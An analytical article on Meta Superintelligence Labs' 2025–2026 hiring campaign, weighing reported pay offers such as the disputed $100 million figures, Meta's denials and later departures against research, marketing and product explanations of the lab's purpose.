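# Meta's 2025 superintelligence hiring: what the pay and the departures say about the lab's purpose

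## Meta Superintelligence Labs and the question its hiring raises

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) is the artificial intelligence division of Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced it on 30 June 2025. It includes all of Meta's AI model, product and research teams, among them FAIR, the fundamental research group founded in 2013. Its head is Alexandr Wang, who previously ran the data-labelling company Scale AI. Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

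In mid-2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple. Some reportedly had offers above $100 million, usually spread over several years (Goldman, 2025, *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*). A few recruits left within weeks and others after about a year. People who follow the company disagree about what it was paying for. Zuckerberg describes a research programme aimed at superintelligence. Some critics think Meta uses the word to attract staff and reassure shareholders, and others think it had fallen behind and wanted better models for its apps and glasses.

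### Why Meta reorganised

Until 2025 Meta's main AI models were the Llama family, large language models (LLMs) that outsiders could download and run. Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025, partly because of its test scores. LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, had ranked a version that Meta had tuned to please human judges, not the one it released to the public. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (The Decoder, 2025). Meta answered that it experiments with many versions. Its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate charge that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

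Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, was blunter. He told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to start a company built on a rival approach, and said he had done almost nothing on the language models since the first Llama. He is therefore not a neutral source, and his account may be second-hand, but his remark about the scores fits what LMArena had already found.

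Meanwhile Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the release had slipped to June and then to "fall or later", and that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. Meta did not comment, and it had never publicly promised a date. Nusca pointed out that OpenAI had run into similar limits with its own flagship models, so the delay alone does not show that Meta was doing unusually badly. The lack of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering) is harder to excuse. Fortune reported that by the end of June Meta had still not released one and was losing ground to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers.

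Zuckerberg first tried to buy AI start-ups. According to unnamed sources relayed by OODA Loop, Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, turned down both a job at Meta and a bid for his start-up, Safe Superintelligence, which was reportedly worth $32 billion at its April fundraising. Meta then tried to recruit the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Its approach to Perplexity, an AI search company, and its talks with Thinking Machines Lab, another young AI company, also failed. These targets fit a research purpose and a product purpose about equally well, since Safe Superintelligence had one stated aim and nothing on sale, while Perplexity had a consumer product.

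Meta did complete a deal with Scale AI. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake and brought in Wang as its first chief AI officer (Fortune, 2026). Microsoft, Amazon and Google had used similar arrangements to hire key people from start-ups. Antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block because no company is formally acquired (Fortune, 2025). The price is much better documented than any researcher's pay. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), the chief financial officer, Susan Li, reported $15.1 billion of investments in non-marketable equity for the quarter, including the Scale stake. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the price was for the company and how much was for Wang.

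### The memo of 30 June 2025

Zuckerberg told staff about the new division in a memo that Fortune obtained and published. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that the goal was "personal superintelligence for everyone", by which Meta means giving every user their own highly capable AI. A month later he expanded on this in a public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which contrasts Meta with unnamed competitors who want to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work".

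The memo gives a target date only for reaching the frontier, a more modest goal than superintelligence. The frontier is the level of the best models anywhere, and in June 2025 those models belonged to competitors. Meta planned to continue work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, because Llama powered its assistant, Meta AI, which had more than a billion monthly users. In parallel, a new lab would start work on successor models meant to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". A company that only wanted a better assistant would set the same target, though reaching it may well be a necessary step towards superintelligence.

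MSL is much larger than the new lab inside it, so the name is easy to misread. It took in "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", which Goldman describes as thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers. Nearly all of them already worked at Meta. The new lab, which Zuckerberg called a "small talent-dense effort", later got the name TBD Lab, and Wang leads it directly. Most of the famous offers were for jobs in that lab. A job cut in FAIR and a resignation from TBD Lab are both losses to MSL, but they are quite different evidence about what the hiring was for.

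Zuckerberg named eleven researchers who had joined or were about to. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google, and one each from Anthropic and Sesame, a start-up that makes voice assistants.

| Recruit | Came from | Work for which the memo gives credit |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning; the o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; o4-mini |
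| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation; earlier image models at Google |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and others |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o, o1-mini, o3 and others; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o; led the perception team |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, o3 and others; led work on synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google | Pre-training for Gemini; reasoning for Gemini 2.5 |
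| Pei Sun | Google | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference (running trained models); 11 earlier years at Meta |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for Maya, its voice assistant |

Most of them had recently built models that other companies were selling, and several had worked on reasoning, which Meta's models lacked. The list was incomplete. The Information counted 14 researchers and two executives hired by then, and estimated that the researchers would cost Meta hundreds of millions of dollars in bonuses, salaries and stock.

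### Three readings of the hiring

Zuckerberg is the obvious proponent of the research reading, in which MSL is a real attempt to develop superintelligence and the pay buys scarce skill. He made his fullest case to investors on the July 2025 results call, arguing that learning from people will not be enough to build something "fundamentally smarter than people", so researchers have to find a way for the system to improve itself. He also argued for a small team of very good people. Hundreds or thousands of engineers can each test changes to Instagram or the advertising system without understanding all of it, but he said research on superintelligence needs "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head".

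By Zuckerberg's account, the pay follows from this. In remarks quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he said that a company about to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing should do whatever it takes to get the "50 or 70" best researchers. He told The Information that their pay was "still quite small" beside the investment in data centres. Meta expected capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion in 2025, and even $700 million a year for researchers would be about one per cent of that.

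He was talking to shareholders and possible recruits, who both had a financial interest in the answer, but later evidence suggests he meant it. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), a podcast from October 2026, he recalled that at the end of 2025 Meta was preparing to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new lab's models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Wang was warning in public that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity may lose control of it. His warning suggests that superintelligence was more than a slogan, although such warnings also make a company's technology sound powerful.

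Wang's appointment fits poorly with the view that the lab exists to do research. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, noted that Meta had put all its AI work under someone who is not a computer scientist. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes the appointment as a bet on an outsider's urgency over a veteran researcher. LeCun objects instead to the lab's method, calling LLMs a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence and the new recruits "completely LLM-pilled". If he is right, Meta has chosen the wrong method but could still be entirely sincere about the goal.

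The marketing reading is that the word superintelligence serves mainly to attract recruits and reassure investors. Om Malik, a journalist who has covered the company since it was a campus website, made a similar argument in *Decoding Zuck's Superintelligence Memo* (om.co, 2025). Malik compared the July letter with Zuckerberg's manifestos of 2012, 2017, 2019 and 2021. Each had grand historical comparisons and vague dates, and each came out when the company was under threat. Malik thought Zuckerberg was using superintelligence as a "marketing phrase" to make his project sound better than competitors' artificial intelligence, and that he also had to justify an enormous budget to Wall Street. But Malik judged about a quarter of the letter to be genuine strategy, citing the spending on infrastructure and the plans for devices.

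Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, was less generous. In *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (2025), he called superintelligence "just a rebrand" of artificial general intelligence, the older term for human-level AI, and observed that Meta's stock had risen almost 10 per cent since the letter. The stock price is weak support, because on 30 July 2025, the day Zuckerberg published the letter, Meta also reported that quarterly revenue had grown 22 per cent, which would lift most share prices on its own. Karpf's point about vocabulary is stronger. Goldman found no agreed definition of superintelligence, and without one outsiders cannot check whether Meta has reached its goal. When an analyst on the July call asked how to tell whether the effort was on track, Zuckerberg first mentioned "the quality of the people on the teams", a measure that counts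 the hiring as progress before the lab has made anything.

Goldman herself gave the clearest statement of the product reading, that MSL exists mainly to supply competitive models for Meta's apps and devices. She called the hurry "an extension of Meta's product machine" and did not think Meta was trying to solve the world's hardest problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have made very advanced AI their central mission, she wrote, while Meta's mission is still to improve the products that keep people on its platforms and seeing advertisements. Meta does depend on advertising, which brought in $46.6 billion of its $47.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2025. Zuckerberg's remarks on the July call also support her view. He listed five business uses for AI, from better advertising to glasses, and described the whole investment as a way to "convert capital into quality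 of products". In August 2026 he published a much longer statement of Meta's AI philosophy, in which PPC Land counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" and none of "advertising".

Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, disagreed with Goldman in her article. He said that Meta was trying to build "the best and most powerful AI models, period", and that superintelligence gave the company "a North Star to rally around". He was defending Meta's seriousness, but his second comment also implies that the label is useful for uniting people inside the company. These readings can all be true. Zuckerberg may want better products, believe that research on superintelligence is the way to get them, and know that the word helps with recruiting. It remains unclear how much each purpose matters to him and which he would give up if they conflicted.

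### What would count as evidence

The readings lead to different expectations, though they differ least on pay. If research is the main purpose, Meta should pay most for rare research ability and tie the money to years of work through stock that vests, or becomes the employee's own in stages. Recruits should stay while they have computing power and freedom, and leave over scientific disagreements. Some of their work should have no obvious use in an app. If Meta mainly wants products, it should pay for people who have already shipped models elsewhere, and it could accept their leaving once the new models worked. Those models should appear quickly in Meta AI and the glasses, while research with no product attached should lose staff and computers. If the main purpose is marketing, the hires should matter most on the day they are announced. Famous names and large rumoured sums would be valuable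 in themselves, departures would hurt mainly when the press noticed them, and Meta's claims would go well beyond what its models could do.

Meta's high pay does not prove that the company is serious about superintelligence. Economists call an action a costly signal if it is so expensive that only someone who means it would take it. The pay is evidence against the crudest marketing story, in which Meta only renamed its old teams. But a costly signal separates two explanations only if a company with the other purpose would be less likely to send it. Meta, with a billion users on a weak assistant and more than $40 billion of advertising revenue every quarter, also has good commercial reasons to outbid everyone for the people who built o3 and Gemini. Zuckerberg defends the pay on the grounds that the sums are small by Meta's standards, which further weakens it as a signal.

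An invented example shows how little such evidence can change a careful observer's view. Suppose the probability that Meta would offer pay on this scale is 0.8 if its main purpose is research and 0.7 if its main purpose is products. Someone who starts with even odds multiplies them by 0.8/0.7 to get 8 to 7 in favour of research, or about 53 per cent. Ten more articles repeating the same offer would not change the odds, because they add no new fact. A choice that would require a sacrifice under one purpose but not the other, such as whether to keep paying for research that no product needs, could change them much more.

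## The $100 million offers: what was claimed, denied and reported

The best-known pay figure came from Sam Altman, chief executive of Meta's competitor OpenAI. On 17 June 2025 he said on his brother Jack's podcast, *Uncapped*, that Meta had started making "giant offers to a lot of people on our team". He described them as "$100M signing bonuses, more than that comp per year", where "comp" (compensation) means all pay. *Altman Slams Meta Over ‘Crazy’ $100M Poaching Offers to Top OpenAI Researchers* (Abdullahi, 2025) also quotes him as "really happy that, at least so far, none of our best people" had accepted. Altman thought that recruiting with "upfront, guaranteed comp" instead of the work itself would give Meta a poor culture.

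Taken literally, Altman's claim meant more than $500 million per person over four years. Siegler, in *$100M AI Signing Bonuses*, thought Altman had probably confused the signing bonus with the whole package, perhaps on purpose. But a week before Altman spoke, the New York Times, citing unnamed people, had already reported "seven- to nine-figure compensation packages" for dozens of researchers, which put the top offers at $100 million or more. The Wall Street Journal wrote on 22 June that Zuckerberg had offered "$100 million packages to some people". Altman's new claim was that recruits would get such a sum just for joining.

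### Meta's reply

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded at a staff meeting on 26 June, and The Verge obtained his remarks. "Sam is just being dishonest here," he said, as quoted in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025). He complained that Altman made it sound as if Meta made such offers "for every single person". He told staff that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium, and that the money was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things". He also said that Altman was making counter-offers to keep people, and was exaggerating because Meta was succeeding in hiring from OpenAI.

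Bosworth's denial was narrower than the word "dishonest" suggests. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites a Wired report that he told employees Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation. Altman had said that "a lot of people" received offers, not that everyone did. The New York Times reported that Meta had approached more than 45 OpenAI researchers and made formal offers to some, including at least one as high as $100 million. Bosworth also had a reason to play the numbers down, because most of the employees listening earned far less. Siegler thinks he was trying to prevent resentment inside the company.

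Lucas Beyer and two colleagues, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had set up OpenAI's Zurich office and were leaving for Meta. On the day of Bosworth's meeting, Beyer posted on X that the $100 million signing bonuses were "fake news". His denial covers only these three people and doesn't address their total pay, and he was about to work for the company whose pay was in dispute. When another user suggested that Altman had named a huge sum so that candidates would feel insulted by Meta's real offers, Beyer agreed that it was "a brilliant move" (Gerut, 2025, *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta*). This guess about Altman's motive would make sense only if most of the real offers were smaller.

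### Wired's report and Meta's denial

In early July, Wired reported larger offers. Several people with direct knowledge of the deals told the magazine that Meta was offering top researchers up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year and some stock that vested immediately (summarized in The Decoder, 2025). Wired also reported that at least ten very large offers had gone to OpenAI employees. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called such statements false and said Meta's packages had been "misrepresented all over the place". In the reported remarks, he did not specify whether the total, the first-year sum or the vesting was wrong.

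Meta may not have paid the largest sums it offered to anyone from OpenAI. Information Age, relaying Wired's sources, reported that none of the recruits on the top packages came from OpenAI. Siegler wrote in early July that everyone seemed to have refused the biggest offers so far. Some OpenAI employees told Wired they doubted they would have as much influence at Meta. The $300 million figure may therefore partly reflect how reluctant those researchers were to move.

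### Ruoming Pang and Matt Deitke

Two of the reported packages were linked to named people. Bloomberg reported on 9 July that Meta had offered Ruoming Pang more than $200 million over several years. Pang had led the team of about 100 people that built Apple's AI models, and Meta confirmed that it had hired him. According to *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million* (Shibu, 2025), most of the money was stock, tied to Meta's share price and to how long he stayed, so he might never receive all of it. Apple did not try to match the offer. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, had made $74.6 million the year before.

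Matt Deitke was 24 and much less established. He had dropped out of a doctoral program, worked on vision and language models at the Allen Institute for AI, and co-founded Vercept, a start-up that had reportedly raised $16.5 million to build AI agents. The New York Times reported that he turned down $125 million, met Zuckerberg, and then accepted up to $250 million over four years (IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta*). Asianet Newsable, relying on the same Times report, wrote that up to $100 million of it could come in the first year.

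GeekWire reported that Vercept's chief executive, Kiana Ehsani, wrote on X that the "comp rumors are true" and joked about visiting Deitke's private island. She is one of the few named sources in this story who knew him. But she posted this about two weeks before the Times published the $250 million figure, so she cannot have been confirming that number.

Pang had already run a team at Apple that worked on improving the models in its products, so hiring him makes sense if Meta mainly wanted to do the same. That motive explains Deitke's hiring less well. He had not led work on a leading commercial model, and Meta reportedly valued him at about fifteen times what investors had put into his company, Vercept. Hiring him looks more like a bet on research talent, although Vercept's agents were also a plausible future product.

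### Signing bonus, first-year pay and total

Much of the dispute comes from using "$100 million" for three different sums: the signing bonus, first-year pay (the bonus plus salary and any stock that vests that year), and total pay over the whole contract. In late June, The Information reported eight-figure cash signing bonuses on top of eight figures in equity each year.

| Date in 2025 | Source | Signing bonus | First-year pay | Whole package |
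|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | New York Times | Not given | Not given | Seven to nine figures |
| 17 June | Altman | $100 million | More than $100 million | Not given |
| 22 June | Wall Street Journal | Not given | Not given | $100 million for some people |
| 27 June | The Information | Eight figures | Bonus plus eight figures in equity | Not given |
| Early July | Wired | Not given | More than $100 million | Up to $300 million over four years |
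| 9 July | Bloomberg, on Pang | Included, size not given | Not given | More than $200 million over several years |
| 31 July | New York Times, on Deitke | Not given | Up to $100 million | Up to $250 million over four years |

Most of these reports fit together. If The Information was right and the equity continued for four years, the smallest such package would be worth $50 million ($10 million at signing and $10 million a year) and the largest nearly $500 million. Totals of $200 million or $300 million are therefore possible without anyone getting a $100 million signing bonus, so Wired could be right about totals while Bosworth and Beyer are telling the truth about bonuses.

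Altman's yearly figure fits Wired's report less well, because the maximum pay Wired reported averages $75 million a year and passes $100 million only in the first year. Stone and Wired directly contradict each other, and nobody outside Meta can settle the disagreement without seeing a contract.

Wired and Bloomberg also reported different vesting terms, which matter more than the argument over the word "bonus". Wired reported stock that vested immediately. Bloomberg reported that the stock was typically tied to performance and might take longer than the usual four years to vest, so someone who left early could forfeit shares. Stock that an employee owns on the first day is effectively a signing bonus, so Bosworth's distinction means little if Wired was right, but it is reasonable if Bloomberg's description was typical. The two outlets may have been describing different people.

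Large upfront payments can also replace the equity that people often give up when they leave a start-up. Bloomberg's sources said Meta might raise the signing bonus for this reason (9to5Mac's *Meta offered Apple’s head of foundation models more than $200M* quotes the passage). A researcher with valuable OpenAI shares would need a lot of money to break even, so a large payment is weak evidence of whether Meta wanted research, products or headlines.

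### The "missionaries" memo and the "best people"

Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort*, concluded that Altman's claim about his best people was at least partly wrong. By 26 June Meta had hired the three Zurich researchers and Trapit Bansal. Two days later reporters learned that Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren were joining Meta too. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called their departure a "huge loss" in a tweet he later deleted.

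Altman had qualified his claim with "at least so far", and it may have been true on 17 June. Meta also failed to recruit some of the people it wanted, reportedly including Noam Brown of OpenAI and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google (Nolan, 2025, *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*). Altman never defined "best", so he could exclude anyone who left. But Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and Yu had led OpenAI's perception team, so neither seems a minor loss.

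On 30 June, the day Zuckerberg announced MSL, Altman wrote to OpenAI's researchers on Slack. He conceded that Meta had "gotten a few great people for sure" but said it had gone "quite far down their list". He added, in a widely quoted line, that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Wilkins reports in *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious* that in the same message Altman saw "much, much more upside" in OpenAI's stock than in Meta's. He also told staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay across the research organisation, and promised to do it "fairly and not just for people who Meta happened to target". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* took this as an admission that the mission might no longer be enough.

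OpenAI was already paying heavily to keep staff before Meta's campaign. Nolan cites reports of top researchers earning more than $10 million a year, and of retention bonuses above $2 million and equity packages above $20 million for staff who might leave for Safe Superintelligence. A first year at $100 million would be ten times a $10 million annual package. Whatever the exact terms of Meta's offers, OpenAI's management took them seriously enough to reconsider its own researchers' pay. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay.

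The memo also contains an early version of the product reading. Altman wrote that other companies treated very advanced AI as "an instrumental goal to some other mission", and predicted that Meta would move on to its "next flavor of the week". This was a sales pitch, meant to stop people resigning. In August, he gave a different account on CNBC, saying that companies were paying so much because they hoped a few people knew "how to discover the remaining ideas to get to superintelligence", which fits the research reading. He also said the money went to "a very small number of people", according to Fortune (2025). That is closer to Bosworth's version than to what Altman said in June.

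### What the publicity means for the marketing reading

A competitor announced the $100 million figure, Bosworth disputed it to staff, and Stone later denied Wired's report to the press. This would be strange if Meta were paying such sums mainly to be talked about, and it is evidence against the idea that Meta planted the story to make its lab look important.

This is fairly weak evidence, however, because Meta had good reasons to deny the figure even if it welcomed the publicity. It needed to calm its existing employees, and it would also want to stop every new candidate from asking for $100 million. Meta could also gain from the story without having started it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described a technology podcast, TBPN, that covered researchers' moves like sports transfers, with baseball-themed posts. Meta had just released a disappointing model, and now it was in the news for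 hiring the people who built its competitors' models.

The publicity could hurt Meta too. Siegler compared the figure to a grenade thrown into the company, because a well-paid engineer may feel underpaid on hearing that a new colleague is getting $100 million. Altman had something to gain from naming a high number, whether or not he believed it. The marketing interpretation is mainly about the word "superintelligence", which Zuckerberg chose and kept using, so Meta's objections to a pay figure do little to refute it.

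### What the offers would cost Meta

If ten people accepted the maximum that Wired reported, $300 million over four years, they would cost Meta $3 billion in total, or $750 million a year. That is a little over 1 per cent of Meta's planned 2025 capital spending of $66 billion to $72 billion. If each of the ten received $100 million in the first year, that year would cost $1 billion, or about 1.5 per cent. This is only an illustration, since "up to" $300 million does not mean that all ten offers were that high, and the people who got the largest offers seem to have refused them.

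Chen later put Meta's budget for talent at $10 billion, according to *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025). The number deserves caution because he was competing with Meta for staff and talking about another company's finances.

Like Zuckerberg, the AI researcher Andrew Ng defended the pay, in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M*, as small compared with the cost of the hardware. A typical software start-up, by contrast, spends 70 to 80 per cent of its money on salaries. At the low end of Meta's planned investment for the year, the ten hypothetical recruits would earn back their cost by making that investment about 1.1 per cent more valuable. Ng added that a new hire may bring insight into a competitor's technology, and that insight would be useful to a company trying to catch up.

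Pay elsewhere at Meta was far below the packages reported for Pang and Deitke. The median employee's total pay in 2024 was $417,400, according to the filings Gerut used. A recruit averaging $75 million a year would earn about 180 times as much. Javier Olivan, the chief operating officer and the best-paid executive that year, received $25.5 million. Research scientists earned between $305,000 and $581,000 a year, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). Meta later offered some engineers who were about to leave between $400,000 and more than $1 million in extra stock over three years (The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*).

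On Meta's July 2025 results call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said she expected employee compensation to be the second-largest driver of expense growth in 2026, after infrastructure. She attributed this to hiring technical staff in priority areas and to a full year's pay for people who had joined during 2025. Her remarks confirm that the hiring was expensive enough to mention to shareholders, but not what any star recruit earns, because they combine the recruits' pay with that of thousands of other employees.

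Public companies in the United States must disclose what they pay their top executives, but not what they pay researchers. Chen and Yu could therefore report, in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*, that Bosworth's later award consisted of 79,324 restricted stock units and 653,865 options. The options with the lowest exercise price become worth exercising only if Meta's shares pass $1,116.08. No such figures are public for Pang or Deitke.

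## Who came, who left and when: Zhao, Gross, Tulloch and others

Researchers' careers are easier to check than their pay, because most of them announce job changes publicly. Shengjia Zhao, Daniel Gross and Andrew Tulloch all joined Meta from competing AI companies. Zhao reportedly almost returned to OpenAI within weeks, then became chief scientist. Gross worked on products and, as of early 2026, was helping to run Meta's computing programme. Tulloch turned down an offer reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion, joined a few months later, and resigned in September 2026.

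### Shengjia Zhao

On 25 July 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Zhao, who had come from OpenAI in June, was MSL's chief scientist and would report to Wang. Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had been "our lead scientist from day one" and that Meta was now formalising the role (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

A month later the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Zhao had threatened to return to OpenAI and had signed the paperwork, and that Meta responded by giving him the title. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) includes both this account and a reply from Meta's Andy Stone, who said that Zhao had co-founded the lab and held a leadership role from the start. Stone's reply doesn't contradict the report, since Zhao could have led the research from the first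 day and still have tried to leave.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the Financial Times. eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* noted that Zuckerberg's June memo named Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, to lead alongside Wang. The memo listed Zhao among the eleven other recruits and did not identify him as their leader. Wagner also wrote that Meta had been looking for a chief scientist for months, which is odd if it already had a lead scientist, though the search may have begun before Zhao arrived.

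If the report is right, Meta kept Zhao by giving him authority, or at least a title. That fits a researcher who cares about directing the work, though a title is also easy for Meta to give and useful to Zhao in any later job. His own public explanation, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, was that he was looking forward to "building asi [artificial superintelligence] and aligning it to empower people". A new chief scientist would probably write something like this whatever had happened in private.

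### Daniel Gross

Gross sold a start-up to Apple in 2013, led AI projects there, and became a prominent investor before co-founding Safe Superintelligence with Ilya Sutskever. When Meta failed to buy that company, it hired Gross. It also hired Friedman, his partner in the venture fund NFDG, and reportedly took a stake in the fund, according to CTech's *I expect miracles*. Money paid for the stake wouldn't be compensation, so even an accurate figure for Gross's salary and stock would leave out part of the deal's cost.

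In his farewell message, Gross called Safe Superintelligence's future "very bright" and said he expected miracles, without criticizing the company. Sutskever became chief executive and told staff and investors that it would stay independent.

According to Fortune (2025), Friedman took charge of AI products and applied research at Meta, and Gross became a vice president of product. In mid-January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a programme meant to build hundreds of gigawatts of AI computing capacity over time. He chose Gross to lead it with Santosh Janardhan, who ran Meta's global infrastructure. Both began reporting directly to Zuckerberg, according to an organisation chart The Information published after the announcement.

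Meta hired a founder from a company whose only stated aim was superintelligence and assigned him first to products and then to computing supply. This seems to be weak evidence that the lab's purpose is to build products. Gross was known as an entrepreneur and investor, so there was no reason to expect him to train models himself. A lab also needs enormous amounts of computing whether it wants to build superintelligence or a better assistant. His move to computing supply was also a promotion, though a strict count of departures from Wang's organisation might include it.

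### Andrew Tulloch

Tulloch had worked at Meta for 11 years before he left for OpenAI in 2023. He then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had offered Tulloch as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years and that Tulloch had declined. Shibu (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Reportedly Made One Person a $1.5 Billion Job Offer*, reports that Zuckerberg invited candidates for such offers to his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, and rearranged Meta's offices so that the superintelligence team sat near him.

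Meta disputed the Journal's description of the offer. The $1.5 billion figure was a maximum that assumed top bonuses and exceptional performance by Meta's stock, a condition that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 repeated in *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Spread over six years, it would average $250 million a year. VentureBeat had earlier reported a claim by the founder of a rival start-up that someone had refused $1.25 billion from Meta over four years, or about $312 million a year. But the founder was competing with Meta for staff, and VentureBeat did not name the candidate.

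A few months after refusing, Tulloch joined TBD Lab. Neither he nor Meta disclosed the terms. Several outlets have since reported the rejected offer as his actual pay. The Next Web (2026) gave his pay as $1.5 billion, and CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* says Meta hired him with that package, though it also reports that he initially turned it down. His actual pay may have been higher or lower, and the amount he gave up by leaving isn't public.

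Tulloch told colleagues on 9 September 2026 that he was leaving Meta. The day before, the company had launched Muse, an assistant that can send emails and shop on a user's behalf. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported that Tulloch had delayed leaving until after the launch of Muse and a new family of models. The report relies on one person briefed on the matter. Tulloch did not say why he was leaving or where he was going, and Meta declined to comment.

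If Albergotti's source is right, Tulloch had decided to leave some time before the launch, so any disagreement he had was probably not about how the launch went. The timing fits the idea that Meta wanted him mainly to get competitive models out, but it would also fit a considerate colleague or someone with a bonus tied to the release. His resignation alone, with no stated reason, isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

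### The departures of August 2025

The first wave of departures came less than two months after Zuckerberg announced MSL. Those who left had quite different histories, although headlines described them as recruits abandoning the superintelligence lab.

| Person | Time at Meta | Place in the organisation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethan Knight | Less than a month | TBD Lab | Returned to OpenAI |
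| Avi Verma | Less than a month, according to Wired | MSL; never started in TBD Lab, according to Meta | Returned to OpenAI |
| Rishabh Agarwal | Since April 2025, before MSL existed | MSL; never started in TBD Lab, according to Meta | Wanted "a different kind of risk" |
| Chaya Nayak | Years | Director of product management for generative AI | Went to OpenAI |

Meta spokesman Dave Arnold confirmed to Field (2025), in *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs*, that Knight was the only active member of TBD Lab to have left. The press had also described Verma and Agarwal as leaving the superintelligence effort, which would bring the total to three. The Decoder called Meta's distinction between active TBD Lab members and others "PR hair-splitting".

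Business Insider counted at least eight departures because it included all of MSL. According to a TipRanks summary, most were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure, and some were newer hires. Meta replied that "some attrition is normal" in an organisation of that size and that most of those who left had been there for years.

The counts of one, three and eight are therefore compatible, but they are shares of groups of different sizes. MSL had thousands of employees, so losing eight over two months was trivial, at less than 0.4 per cent of staff. TBD Lab was far smaller. If it had already reached 50 people, the low end of what Zuckerberg wanted, Knight's departure alone would have been a loss of 2 per cent.

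None of these counts fully shows whether the people Meta recruited that summer stayed, which is what matters here. Agarwal and Nayak shouldn't count, since both were at Meta before the campaign. Verma should, because Meta had apparently hired him and lost him within a month, whether or not he ever worked in TBD Lab. That leaves two named departures, Knight and Verma, plus any of the newer hires Business Insider reported who were not those two. The number is embarrassing for a company that had just spent so much on recruiting, but it doesn't amount to a collapse.

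### The eleven from the June memo, and the traffic of 2026

The eleven researchers Zuckerberg named in June 2025 make a better sample than the people in the August headlines, because he chose them before anyone knew who would leave. Jiahui Yu, who left Meta in August 2026, is the only one whose exit is confirmed, so at least one in eleven, or 9 per cent, had left by December 2026. The other ten should not be reported as retained, because a lack of news about someone is poor evidence that they still work at Meta.

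In the month Yu left, Luke Metz joined MSL from OpenAI to work under Wang, according to Fried (2026) in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Metz had left OpenAI in 2024 to help found Thinking Machines and had returned to OpenAI earlier in 2026, so Meta was perhaps his third employer that year, and he may not stay long. But he had offers from several labs and still chose Meta a full year after the August departures, which would be surprising if word had spread that MSL was a lab in name only.

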